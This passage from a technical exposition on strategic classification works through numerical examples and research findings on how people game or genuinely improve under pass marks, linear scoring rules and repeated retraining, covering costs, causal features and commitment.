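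Separable costs are convenient but restrictive. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that they make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. That is reasonable for books alone, since anybody can throw books away. But it also implies, implausibly, that if one applicant has 100 books and a weak essay and another has ten books and a strong essay, one of them could turn into the other at no cost. Separable costs are safest when the model follows a single score, such as an exam mark.

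A rough cost function may still be better than none. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs based on what a spammer would lose by editing a message. For instance, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their rule was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was substantially wrong.

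### A pass mark that people can reach

In this invented example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people with a quality of 60 or more are qualified. Each person's score equals her quality unless she games. Passing is worth 10 to her, and each point she adds by gaming takes 1 away from that benefit, so she will add up to ten points to pass.

If the designer sets the pass mark at 60, everyone with a quality of 50 or more passes, and one person in ten passes when they shouldn't. A designer who foresees this sets the mark at 70. People with a quality of 60 can just reach it, nobody below 60 finds it worthwhile to try, and every decision is correct.

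| Pass mark | People who game | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Average cost of passing for the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 to 60 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 65 | 55 to 65 | 5% | 0% | 0.31 |
| 70 | 60 to 70 | 0% | 0% | 1.25 |
| 75 | 65 to 75 | 0% | 5% | 2.81 |

The higher mark hasn't reduced gaming, because at every mark in the table a tenth of the population games and spends an average of 5 each. Raising the mark from 60 to 70 changes who games, from only unqualified people to only qualified ones. Hutton and colleagues observe that gaming by qualified people doesn't reduce the designer's accuracy, because accepting them is the right decision. A designer who looks only at accuracy would therefore think the problem solved, even though people with a quality between 60 and 70 now have to game to be accepted, which they didn't have to do when the mark was 60.

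*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls the quantity in the last column the *social burden*. It is the least a qualified person has to spend to be sure of passing, averaged over all qualified people, whether or not they spend it. The paper proves that any rule more accurate than the one a designer would use if she ignored gaming also imposes a larger burden. In the example, the reasonable marks run from 60 to 70. Any higher mark is less accurate and imposes a larger burden.

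Within that range, the choice depends on what else is at stake. Milli and colleagues discuss aid after a natural disaster, where the people in need may find it very hard to change their features, but any money paid to people who gamed the rule leaves less for those in need. The researchers recommend a mark in the middle. The numbers in the table support a compromise, because moving from 60 to 65 removes half the errors and imposes only a quarter of the burden that a mark of 70 would.

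The proof relies on a strong assumption that how hard it is for a person to change her features depends only on how likely people with her old and new features are to be qualified. Two changes that raise this likelihood equally must be equally hard, so no feature can be unusually easy to fake. Real rules often include features that are unusually easy to fake, and a designer who drops one may gain accuracy without adding to the burden.

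The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a 58 on this scale for their best rates. Among people who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher cut-off leaves more of them below it, with more points to gain. When the researchers assumed a fixed cost per point, the gap in burden between the two groups widened with every increase in the cut-off. Because the cost per point is assumed, the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

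### When some people game more easily

*Gaming ability* is how far a person shifts a feature for a given incentive. So far, everyone in the example has had the same ability. Now suppose half the people at every level of quality pay 2 per point. They will buy at most five points, while the other half will still buy up to ten.

| Pass mark | Pass from, at 1 per point | Pass from, at 2 per point | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
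|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 55 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 65 | 55 | 60 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | 0% | 2.5% |

The mark of 70, which was perfect before, now rejects qualified people who find it too hard to reach. A mark of 65 lets them in, along with some unqualified people who can game the score easily. At any mark from 65 to 70, the designer gets 2.5% of decisions wrong, and her choice only affects which kind of mistake she makes. If both kinds matter equally, 65 is the better choice because the burden is lower.

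A more complicated rule wouldn't help. Somebody with a quality of 59 who pays 1 per point can show any score up to 69, and somebody with a quality of 60 who pays 2 can show any score up to 65. The first person can show any score the second can, so no rule based on this score alone can accept the second and reject the first. The designer could set a separate mark for each half if she knew who was in which, but she usually doesn't.

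*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general. Each person has a *natural action*, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability. An observer sees one number that mixes the two. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from that number about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. In the example, if passing becomes worth 20 instead of 10, the lowest achievable error doubles to 5%. When each point was equally hard for everyone to gain, higher stakes didn't have to cause errors, because the designer could raise the mark to 80 and still sort everyone correctly.

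Gaming destroys the information in a score only when people's ability to game it differs in ways that the designer can't see and that don't match their quality. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) contrasts this with the classic economic model of signalling, in which better candidates always find it easier to send a stronger signal. In that model, the signal can reveal everyone's quality exactly, however much effort goes into it. Before blaming gaming for an uninformative score, a modeller should therefore find out how gaming ability is distributed and whether qualified people have more or less of it.

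Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who already see them. For example, if landlords start checking credit scores, people gain more from raising their scores, and lenders may learn less from them.

### A formula for gradual rewards

A pass mark suits yes-or-no decisions. Other rules give a little more for every extra point, as when a better credit score lowers the interest rate. For these, economists often use a linear form. The rule puts a weight β on a feature, and a person with gaming ability γ chooses how far to shift it, m, to maximise

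βm − m²/(2γ)

The first term is her gain and the second is her cost. One more unit of shift brings her β and costs her m/γ, and the two are equal at

m = βγ

If her natural level is η, the designer sees x = η + βγ. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* uses this form with an extra constant, which measures how easily everyone can manipulate the feature and is set to 1 here.

Suppose Ana has a natural level of 50 and a gaming ability of 10, and Ben has a natural level of 52 and a gaming ability of 4. With a weight of β = 0.5, Ana shows 55 and Ben shows 54, so Ana ranks first even though Ben's natural level is higher. With β = 0.2, Ana shows 52 and Ben shows 52.8, which is the right order. The order switches at β = ⅓. If both had the same gaming ability, they would shift equally at any weight, and the designer could subtract the shift.

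The same applies to a whole population. If natural level and gaming ability have the same variance and are unrelated, the share of the variation in x that comes from natural level is 1/(1 + β²). This share is 94% at β = 0.25, 80% at β = 0.5 and 50% at β = 1. The weight a designer chooses therefore also determines how informative the feature will be, which complicates any later retraining.

In Frankel and Kartik's slides on *Improving Information*, γ can stand for a person's skill, how much she gains from a better result, or how willing she is to cheat. These all enter the formula in the same way, so someone who cares twice as much about the result shifts exactly as far as someone who finds shifting half as burdensome. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting scores, but it does for working out the burden, because the first person bears twice as much of it as the second for the same shift.

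The linear form has no threshold, so the top scorer games as much as anyone else with the same ability. A modeller who used this form to model a pass mark would predict gaming by people who have nothing to gain from it.

### How well people respond

In all these models, people work out their best response without error. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with 100 people in the United States, recruited online in September 2024. Each participant had ten hours to divide among parts of a relative's college application, such as a résumé and a cover letter. An accurate bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave each part. Each part improved by 5 points an hour for the first four hours spent on it, 2.5 for the next four, and 1 after that. The researchers randomly assigned people to see two or four parts, with roughly equal or clearly unequal weights.

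| Version | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important part, by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 4.1 hours with four. They spent too much time on the least important part, by an average of 2.1 hours with two parts and 1.8 hours with four. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that most participants perceived large weights as smaller than they were and small weights as larger.

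A simpler habit, splitting time evenly, would produce much the same results. An even split is a best answer in both versions with similar weights and a wrong one in both versions with unequal weights. The average mistakes are also about 70–75% as large as an even split would produce. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention that some people may prefer to put something into every part. Changing the weights would affect people who misread them but not people who ignore them, so the two explanations lead to different predictions. The task was also hypothetical and took about five minutes, and an applicant with a loan at stake might try harder or pay for advice.

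Mistakes like these can help or harm the designer, depending on who makes them. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse with people who misjudge its rule than with people who game it perfectly, if most of those who fall short of the mark are qualified. The first version of the pass-mark example, where everyone pays 1 per point, shows both cases. With the mark at 60, everyone who games is unqualified, so each failed attempt prevents a wrong acceptance. With the mark at 70, everyone who games is qualified, so each failed attempt causes a wrong rejection.

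Suppose only a share p of the people who would gain from gaming succeed at it. With a threshold of 60, 10p% of decisions are wrong, and with a threshold of 70, 10(1 − p)% are wrong. Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 therefore reduces errors only if more than half of these people succeed. When a rule is new, few people may know how to game it. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations, and they suggest raising the threshold gradually as such knowledge spreads.

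Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, model several biases at once using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Their simulated applicants mind losses more than they value equal gains, have only a rough idea of where they stand, and exaggerate small chances of success. A designer who expects perfectly rational responses may set the bar too high because she anticipates gaming that never happens (*over-defence*), or too low because people game more than is worthwhile for them (*under-defence*).

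Their standard setting multiplies losses by 2.25. In the pass-mark example, people then buy at most 4.4 points instead of ten. A mark of 70 therefore rejects everyone between 60 and 65.6, all of whom would have passed a mark of 60 without gaming. A mark of 64.4 would sort everyone correctly. A shared bias works like a higher cost, and a designer who knows its size can allow for it. If the bias varies from person to person, it makes scores harder to interpret, just as differences in gaming ability do.

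Lv and colleagues ran simulations on six datasets on subjects such as credit, income and spam. A rule trained to expect perfect responses lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated people were biased. A second rule, trained to expect the biases, was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first on these biased people. When people responded perfectly, the second rule was within about a point of the first on five datasets and three points worse on the other. But the same theory supplied both the simulated people's biases and the biases the second rule was trained to expect. The results show how much accuracy a rule can lose when it assumes the wrong behaviour, but they don't show whether real applicants have these biases.

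People may also skip the calculation and copy somebody who succeeded. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026), each simulated person looks at similar people whom the rule has accepted and, if the change is worth making, alters her features to resemble one of them. If she can't see anybody suitable, she does nothing. Standard rules typically lost 2–4% of their accuracy when everyone behaved this way, and 1–2% when about half did.

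Those losses are fairly small, but imitation changes what the model has to contain. A modeller can work out a person's best response from her own features and the rule, but to predict imitation, the modeller also needs to know who has already passed and who can see them. A qualified person with no successful applicants around her may never try, even if the change would be easy. Milli and colleagues describe something similar among high-achieving students from poor families. Many of them don't apply to selective colleges that would cost them less after financial aid, apparently because they have less access to information about college. A model that assumed these students had the same costs and knowledge as everyone else would wrongly predict that they apply.

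## Telling gaming from real improvement

In the pass-mark example, a person who adds ten points to her score is no better qualified than before. If the score is an exam mark and she gets the points by studying, she may well be. Suppose everything else in the example stays the same, so people still need a quality of 60 to be qualified and will still add up to ten points to pass, but a share s of every added point is now real. With a pass mark of m, the weakest person who responds starts at m − 10 and ends with a true quality of m − 10 + 10s. If that is at least 60, nobody passes who shouldn't, so the lowest mark without errors is

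m = 70 − 10s

| Share of added points that is real | Lowest mark without errors | Qualified afterwards, at that mark | Qualified afterwards, at a mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 65 | 45% | 40% |
| All | 60 | 50% | 40% |

A designer who assumes that every response is gaming sets the mark at 70 in all three cases. Her accuracy is perfect, but up to a tenth of the population never learns material they would have studied if the mark had been lower.

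Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove a more general version for a single feature. When responses improve outcomes, the best cut-off lies between the one that would be best if nobody responded and the one that would be best if every response were gaming. They also simulated responses on five real datasets. With American census data on income, 725 people improved under a rule designed on the assumption that people would only game it, and 2,310 improved under a rule designed on the assumption that they would improve. The second kind of rule led to more improvement in four of the five datasets.

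They also show that the best gaming-only rule makes no more errors than the best rule that ignores responses, which is some reassurance for a designer who can't tell how much of a response is real. That guarantee doesn't cover how many people improve, and it may not hold for rules trained on real data. On law-school records, their trained gaming-only rule got 30% of decisions wrong, compared with 5% for the rule that ignored responses. All these results also assume that a person who acquires new features becomes as likely to succeed as people who had them all along, which is often in doubt.

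### One kind of effort, several features

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a designer who wants people to put in one kind of effort and not another. A person has a fixed budget of effort, B, and divides it among several activities, with xⱼ going to activity j. A matrix of conversion rates, α, gives the amount that each activity adds to each feature. The designer sees only the features:

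Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …)

Each function fᵢ always rises with effort, but it may rise more slowly as effort grows. The designer then turns the features into a score. As in the multitask model, she can't reward effort directly. But since the budget is fixed, she only has to worry about how people divide their effort, not how hard they work.

Suppose a teacher marks a test and homework. The table shows how much one unit of effort adds to each mark and to two possible grades, one that counts only the test and one that is the sum of both marks.

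| Activity | Test | Homework | Grade, test only | Grade, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cheating on the test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only the test counts, the student cheats. If the two marks count equally, she studies, even though studying isn't the quickest way to raise either one. She also studies if the test counts for anywhere between 40% and 60% of the grade.

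If an hour of studying adds only 0.4 to each mark, no weights will make studying the student's best choice. The student can replace that hour with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, get the same two marks, and have 0.2 hours left to raise them. This doesn't depend on the weights, so no other formula that rewards higher marks will work either.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem concerns *monotone* rules, under which raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always some feature worth raising. If any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, then a linear rule, which is a weighted sum of the features, can too. A chart of the example, with the test on one axis and homework on the other, makes this plausible. Each activity is plotted by what one unit of it adds. Cheating is at (1, 0), copying is at (0, 1), and mixtures of the two lie on the straight line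 between them. Studying at (0.6, 0.6) is beyond that line, so another straight line can pass through it with cheating and copying both below it. The slope of this second line gives the weights. Studying at (0.4, 0.4) falls short of the first line, so some mixture of cheating and copying adds more to both marks. Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but they don't affect whether working weights exist.

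The theorem suggests looking for a second feature that the desired effort also raises but the easiest way to fake the first does not. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a restaurant owner can pay for good reviews on a review site or pay people to check in at the restaurant, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors, so the site may do well to rank restaurants on a balance of the two.

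But the designer has to know the conversion rates, and they have to be the same for everyone. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes later work in which the rates differ between people and nonlinear rules can beat linear ones. Suppose studying again adds 0.6, but cheating adds 1.4 for one student and copying adds 1.4 for another. The first student studies only if the test counts for 40–43% of the grade, and the second only if it counts for 57–60%, so no weighting gets both to study. If the grade is the lower of the two marks, both study.

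Ahmadi and colleagues also describe a model with several rounds, in which improvement lasts but gaming has to be repeated. The designer can then induce more kinds of effort than in a single round. Suppose that what the student for whom studying adds only 0.4 learns this term still counts next term. With equal weights, an hour of study now adds 0.4 to each of four marks over the two terms, or 1.6 in total, while an hour of cheating still adds 1. She therefore studies this term, but in her last term she goes back to cheating or copying.

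### What causes what

Studying obviously improves a student and cheating doesn't, but in many other cases nobody knows which responses bring real improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) shows that the designer of a rule can't avoid this question. It defines the improvement a rule brings about as the average change in the true outcome caused by people's responses to the rule. If that change is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

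Their running example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of contributors are good engineers, against 40% of everyone else. Contributing may teach people to program well, in which case an applicant who starts contributing to get the job becomes a better engineer. Or good engineers may enjoy contributing, in which case starting to contribute doesn't make her any better. The company's past data would look the same in both cases, but Shrivastava and colleagues' assumption about new features holds only in the first.

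Miller and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If a procedure could take any dataset, along with the cost of changing each feature, and either find a rule that encourages improvement or correctly report that none exists, a designer could use it to test for causation. The designer would take two linked features, treat one as the outcome, and let people change only the other. The procedure would find a rule only if the changeable feature causes the outcome. By repeating this for every linked pair, the designer could find the direction of every causal link in the data. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average. But past data alone generally can't settle those directions, so no procedure that relies only on such data can always succeed. Miller and colleagues take this to show that the designer needs causal knowledge from somewhere, not that good incentives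 are impossible.

A rule doesn't have to use only features that cause the outcome. A test mark is an effect of knowledge rather than a cause of it, but a test can still make people study. Whether rewarding a feature improves the outcome depends on the easiest way to raise that feature. Rewarding a causal feature can also make the outcome worse, as in a toy example about car insurance from *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020), where the insurer can't observe how carefully people drive. The last column of the table is calculated from the example's numbers and shows how much safer customers become if the insurer rewards each feature equally strongly.

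| Feature rewarded | Does it make people safer in itself? | Likely response | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | No | Buy a new car and drive carefully to protect it | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | No, but careful parents often drive one | None that affects safety | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Yes, a little | Learn to ride and develop a taste for thrills | −1 |

The minivan helps predict accidents and the licence has a causal effect, but car ownership is the only one of the three that makes customers safer when the insurer rewards it. No single rule here is best for predicting outcomes, improving them and learning what causes them, so a modeller has to decide which of these the rule is for.

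Shavit and colleagues also suggest that the designer get the missing knowledge by experiment, since people respond to whatever rule she publishes. She gives one group a rule that rewards nothing and, for each feature, gives another group a rule that rewards only that feature. She then sets each feature's weight in proportion to the gain in average outcome over the first group. In the insurance example, she would reward car ownership, penalise motorcycle licences half as strongly and ignore minivans. Decisions are less accurate while the experiment runs, and she has to wait for the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend the method for outcomes like short-term creditworthiness, but not for long-term professional success.

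### Rules for people who can do both

Most loan applicants can both game and improve. They can move spending between credit cards to look more reliable, or take a course in managing money that may make them more reliable. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' models, every feature is either an improvement feature or a gaming feature, and people raise whichever gains them the most for the effort. If that is an improvement feature, the bank can require what it wants, because everyone who responds becomes qualified. If it is a gaming feature, the bank can raise the pass mark and still sort everyone correctly, but it gives up the chance to make more people creditworthy.

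Sorting features into two kinds can be too crude. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that the same visible change can come from different hidden causes, only some of which affect the outcome. A student's homework mark may rise because she studied or because she copied. It is safer to classify what people do, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's matrix does.

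In Ahmadi and colleagues' other model, the bank adopts some criteria from a list and lends to anyone who meets at least one of them. Each applicant meets whichever adopted criterion costs her least. In this invented example, the numbers are costs, and a dash means that the applicant can't meet the criterion at a worthwhile cost.

| Applicant | Low card balances | Money course | Year of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
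| Carla | 1, by gaming | 4, by improving | – |
| David | – | 2, by gaming | 5, by improving |
| Elena | – | – | 3, by improving |
| Farid | – | 3, by improving | – |

Suppose the bank wants no bad loans at all. If it adopts all three criteria, Carla games her card balances. Dropping other criteria wouldn't stop her, so the bank has to drop the card balance criterion, and she then takes the course and learns something. But David gets his certificate without learning anything, so the bank has to drop the course too. David now saves for a year and becomes a good borrower, while Carla and Farid can no longer qualify. The bank makes two good loans and no bad ones. If it had kept the course and accepted one bad loan, to David, it would have made three good ones.

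Removing criteria one at a time like this always yields the most good loans possible without a bad one. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if the bank tolerates some bad loans, finding the best set of criteria is NP-hard, as it was for general manipulation costs. A bank with ten criteria can still find the best set by checking all 1,024 combinations.

### The price of using only causal features

A designer may still prefer causal features, because people who change them are at least more likely to improve, but using only these features can make predictions less accurate. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. They sorted each task's features into those that clearly cause the outcome, those that arguably do, and the rest. Models that used every feature were the most accurate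 in all 16 tasks, both on the population they were trained on and on a new one. In seven tasks, models restricted to clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everybody.

*When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy figures for boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, with the same three sets of features.

| Features used | Original population | New population |
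|---|---|---|
| Clearly causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Clearly or arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that other features can stand in for unmeasured causes, as the minivan stands in for careful driving. The strict choice loses four percentage points on the original population and seven on a new one, while the looser choice loses less than half a point on either.

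In these datasets, though, nobody was changing their features to influence a prediction. The figures measure the accuracy a designer loses by leaving out features before any gaming starts. That loss may be offset later if gaming would have ruined those features. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features predicted better only when conditions had changed a great deal. Shavit and colleagues split a rule's error into the error on people as they were and the error in predicting how their responses change the outcome. The more people respond, the more the second error matters to this comparison.

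A causal feature isn't necessarily a good incentive. In the diabetes prediction task, the clearly causal features included sex, education, marital status and past smoking, which most people can do little about before an assessment. People can change their exercise and diet, but these were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also leads people to change them.

### When the same action gets a different label

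Critics of these models object that the distinction between gaming and improvement is a value judgement presented in technical terms. The modellers largely agree. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the evaluator as "having an opinion" about which effort to promote, and Miller and colleagues accept that the labels often express a moral judgement, usually the system operator's.

A designer who knows which features are causal still has to decide which changes to encourage. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, consider a score for the risk of heart disease. A patient can lower her cholesterol by eating better or by taking statins. Both reduce the risk, so both count as improvement by Miller and colleagues' definition, but a doctor may want to encourage only the better diet. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore let the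 designer specify which features are desirable, separately from which are causal.

In the classroom example, a lot can depend on which activities we call gaming. Suppose the activity that adds 1 to the test score is practising on past papers instead of copying. Some teachers call that gaming, and others call it revision. Let an hour of study be worth 1 to the teacher, an hour of past papers v, and an hour of copying nothing. Changing v doesn't affect the student's best response to any given weights, but it does affect which rule is best for the teacher.

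| Value of past papers, v | Best rule if studying adds 0.6 to each mark | Best rule if studying adds 0.4 to each mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure gaming) | Equal weights | None achieves anything |
| 0.5 | Equal weights | Test only |
| 1 (as good as study) | Equal weights or test only | Test only |
| 1.5 | Test only | Test only |

So the objection is correct, and a modeller can use the model to see when it matters. If studying adds 0.6, two teachers who put v at 0.2 and 0.9 disagree about whether past papers are gaming, but both should choose equal weights. If studying adds only 0.4, a teacher who puts v at zero has no reason to grade at all, while one who puts it slightly higher should grade on the test alone. The modeller can run the calculation under each label that people seriously defend, and ask them to settle the argument only if the best rule changes. Part of the argument may also be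 about facts. A school could find out whether past papers help students in their later work, but not how much that should count against a broader education.

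## Adding the designer's reaction

The designers in the earlier models either ignore people's responses or foresee them exactly. Many real designers instead retrain the rule after people have adapted to it. A model in which the designer chooses a single number is enough to show where this can lead.

### Retraining with one feature

Each person has a quality q, which the designer wants to predict, and a gaming ability γ. As in the formula for gradual rewards, a person who faces a weight of β shifts her feature by βγ, so the designer sees

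x = q + βγ

and predicts quality as βx. Quality has variance 1, gaming ability has variance v, and the two are unrelated. In each round the designer subtracts the average from everybody's score, so a shift that everyone makes equally does no harm.

The prediction βx equals βq + β²γ. Its average squared distance from q is

error = (1 − β)² + vβ⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the damage from gaming. That damage grows fast as the weight rises, because people game the feature more and the designer also relies on it more. A designer who ignores the feature (β = 0) has an error of 1.

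To retrain, the designer finds out the true quality of a sample of people, perhaps through a survey, and fits a straight line that predicts q from x. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and q, which is 1, divided by the variance of x, which is 1 + vβ². So

β_next = 1/(1 + vβ²)

Suppose v = 2. Before anyone games, x equals q, so the designer starts with β = 1 and expects no error at all.

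| Round | Weight | Error the designer expects from past data | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Eventually | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The first rule does twice as badly as ignoring the feature. The designer sees heavy gaming and cuts the weight to a third. People then game much less, the feature looks reliable again, and she raises the weight too far. The rules that look best on past data (rounds 1, 3 and 5) do worst in use.

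The swings shrink here, and the weight settles near 0.59. That is the stable rule for this model, because a designer who uses 0.59 and retrains gets 0.59 again. If b is the stable weight, each retraining multiplies a small gap between the current weight and b by −2(1 − b). With b = 0.59 this factor is −0.82, so each retraining moves the weight to the other side of b and 18% closer to it.

When v is above 4, b is below one half and the gap grows instead. A stable weight still exists, but retraining moves away from it and ends up alternating between two weights that add up to 1 and multiply to 1/v. At v = 12, these weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. The error alternates between 0.83 and 8.2, so every second rule has about eight times the error of having no rule.

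A designer can stop the alternation by reacting less. If she moves only halfway to the weight estimated from the new data, the weights at v = 12 are 1, 0.54, 0.38 and 0.37, and then stay at 0.37. She can also retrain on the data from all rounds instead of only the latest. This method takes longer to settle because the disastrous first round stays in the data. The second weight is 0.08 and the tenth is 0.34. Both methods lead to the stable weight of 0.37, which isn't the best weight she could choose.

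### Keeping a rule that the data argue against

With v = 2, the error formula is lowest at β = 0.5, where the error is 0.375. Retraining settles at 0.59, with an error of 0.41. The designer needs commitment to stay at 0.5, because the weight that best fits data from people who face 0.5 is 0.67, with an error of only 0.33 on those data. If she switches to 0.67, people game more and the error rises to 0.51.

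Frankel and Kartik explain why the best weight is lower than the stable one by splitting the error in two. Some of it is information that gaming has destroyed, which no use of the data could recover. The rest comes from using the remaining information badly. In the small model with v = 2, the two parts are:

| Weight | Information lost to gaming | Loss from misusing the data | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
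| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The designer makes the best possible use of her data at the stable weight. Lowering the weight slightly therefore barely worsens her use of the data, but even that small change reduces gaming. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is above zero but below every positive stable weight, whether or not gaming ability is correlated with quality.

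The stable weight solves vβ³ + β = 1, and the best weight, which is lower, solves 2vβ³ + β = 1. A designer who can commit to a weight therefore picks the one that retraining would lead to if gaming ability had twice its actual variance. As v grows, the ratio of the best weight to the stable one falls from 1 towards 0.79, so in this model the correction always lowers the weight by less than about 21%.

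The gain in accuracy is also modest when gaming ability is unrelated to quality, with commitment cutting the stable rule's error by at most about 9%. The people who face the rule benefit more. If their costs are quadratic, as the gradual-reward formula assumes, their total cost of gaming is proportional to β² and falls by 28% when the weight drops from 0.59 to 0.5. Accuracy can improve much more when gaming ability and quality are correlated. Frankel and Kartik find cases in which the stable rule is nearly as bad as ignoring the data and the committed rule is nearly perfect.

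A search engine or a government agency can commit to a formula by publishing it and sticking to it. Lenders in a competitive market can't, because they share the same credit scores, and a lender that deliberately gave those scores too little weight would give up useful information that its rivals could use. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect such a market to end up at the stable rule, and they mention government policy and collusion as ways to do better. A designer who can commit still needs an estimate of v to find the best weight, while retraining works without one.

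With an estimate of v, she could also build the restraint into the retraining itself. Statisticians often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, to keep a rule from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. In the small model, a penalty of δ times the squared weight changes the retraining formula to 1/(1 + δ + vβ²). With v = 2 and δ = 0.5, retraining settles at exactly 0.5, faster than unpenalised retraining settles at 0.59. At v = 12, where ordinary retraining never settles, a penalty of 1.13 brings it to the best weight of 0.31. With the penalty in place, the designer can follow her data in every round without committing separately to a smaller weight.

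### Retraining with several features

A penalty of this kind treats all features alike, which can be a mistake when some are easier to fake than others. Björkegren and colleagues give an example with two behaviours. The first predicts better in old data but is easier to fake. LASSO, a common penalty that removes weak features from a rule altogether, drops the second behaviour first and keeps the one that people will game. The researchers' own method accounts for how hard each behaviour is to fake and shifts weight to the second. They also describe work by the economist Ian Ball, who in 2019 extended Frankel and Kartik's framework to several features and studied how the outcome depends on the designer's ability to commit.

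Björkegren and colleagues compared their method with retraining in a simulation chosen to show how standard approaches can fail. In the simulation, a policymaker observes three behaviours. The first matters thirty times as much as either of the others for the right decision, but it is the easiest to fake. The retrained rules in the table use the data from all earlier rounds.

| Rule | Squared error if nobody responds | Squared error once people respond |
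|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.11 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Anticipates gaming, correct costs | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Anticipates gaming, wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Wrong costs, then retrained twice | 10.7 | 2.5 |

Making the same decision for everybody would give an error of about 10, judging by the simulation's settings. Ordinary regression gives an error almost four hundred times that. Retraining removes most of this error within a few rounds, but it takes about a thousand rounds to get close to the rule that anticipates gaming. A designer who needs a new survey for each round, or who has to wait a year to see which loans go bad, will never complete that many. When the policymaker retrained on the latest round only, the rule alternated between high and low weights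 on the first behaviour, as the small model does when v is above 4.

In the row with wrong costs, the designer assumes that faking is twice as costly as it really is, and ignores how faking one behaviour makes another easier or harder to fake. The resulting rule does slightly worse than treating everyone the same. Even so, it avoids the two catastrophic rounds at the start, and two retrainings then bring its error down to 2.5. When neither a rough cost estimate nor retraining is good enough by itself, it may be sensible to launch with the estimate and then retrain.

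This simulation makes every rule that holds up under gaming look better than it otherwise would, because people who naturally do more of the first behaviour are ten times better at gaming, so their gaming reveals who they are. That is why the best rule has an error of 9.2 when nobody responds and only 1.94 when people do. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), an updated version of the paper, gave the greater ability to a random half of the population instead. The rule that anticipates gaming then had an error of 6.86, a much smaller improvement on the error of about 10 from treating everyone the same. Retraining on the latest round had still not settled after a thousand rounds, with its error swinging between roughly 1,100 and 8,400.

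The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) adds that retraining on all past data dampens these swings, but takes several rounds to settle and still performs worse than the rule that anticipates gaming. It also suggests, based on a field experiment in Kenya, that costs may not have to be exact as long as the rule avoids weights that encourage heavy gaming. The earlier simulation is a reason for caution. The policymaker with the wrong costs ranked the three behaviours correctly from easiest to hardest to fake, but her error was still more than five times what it would have been with the correct costs.

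### When retraining settles

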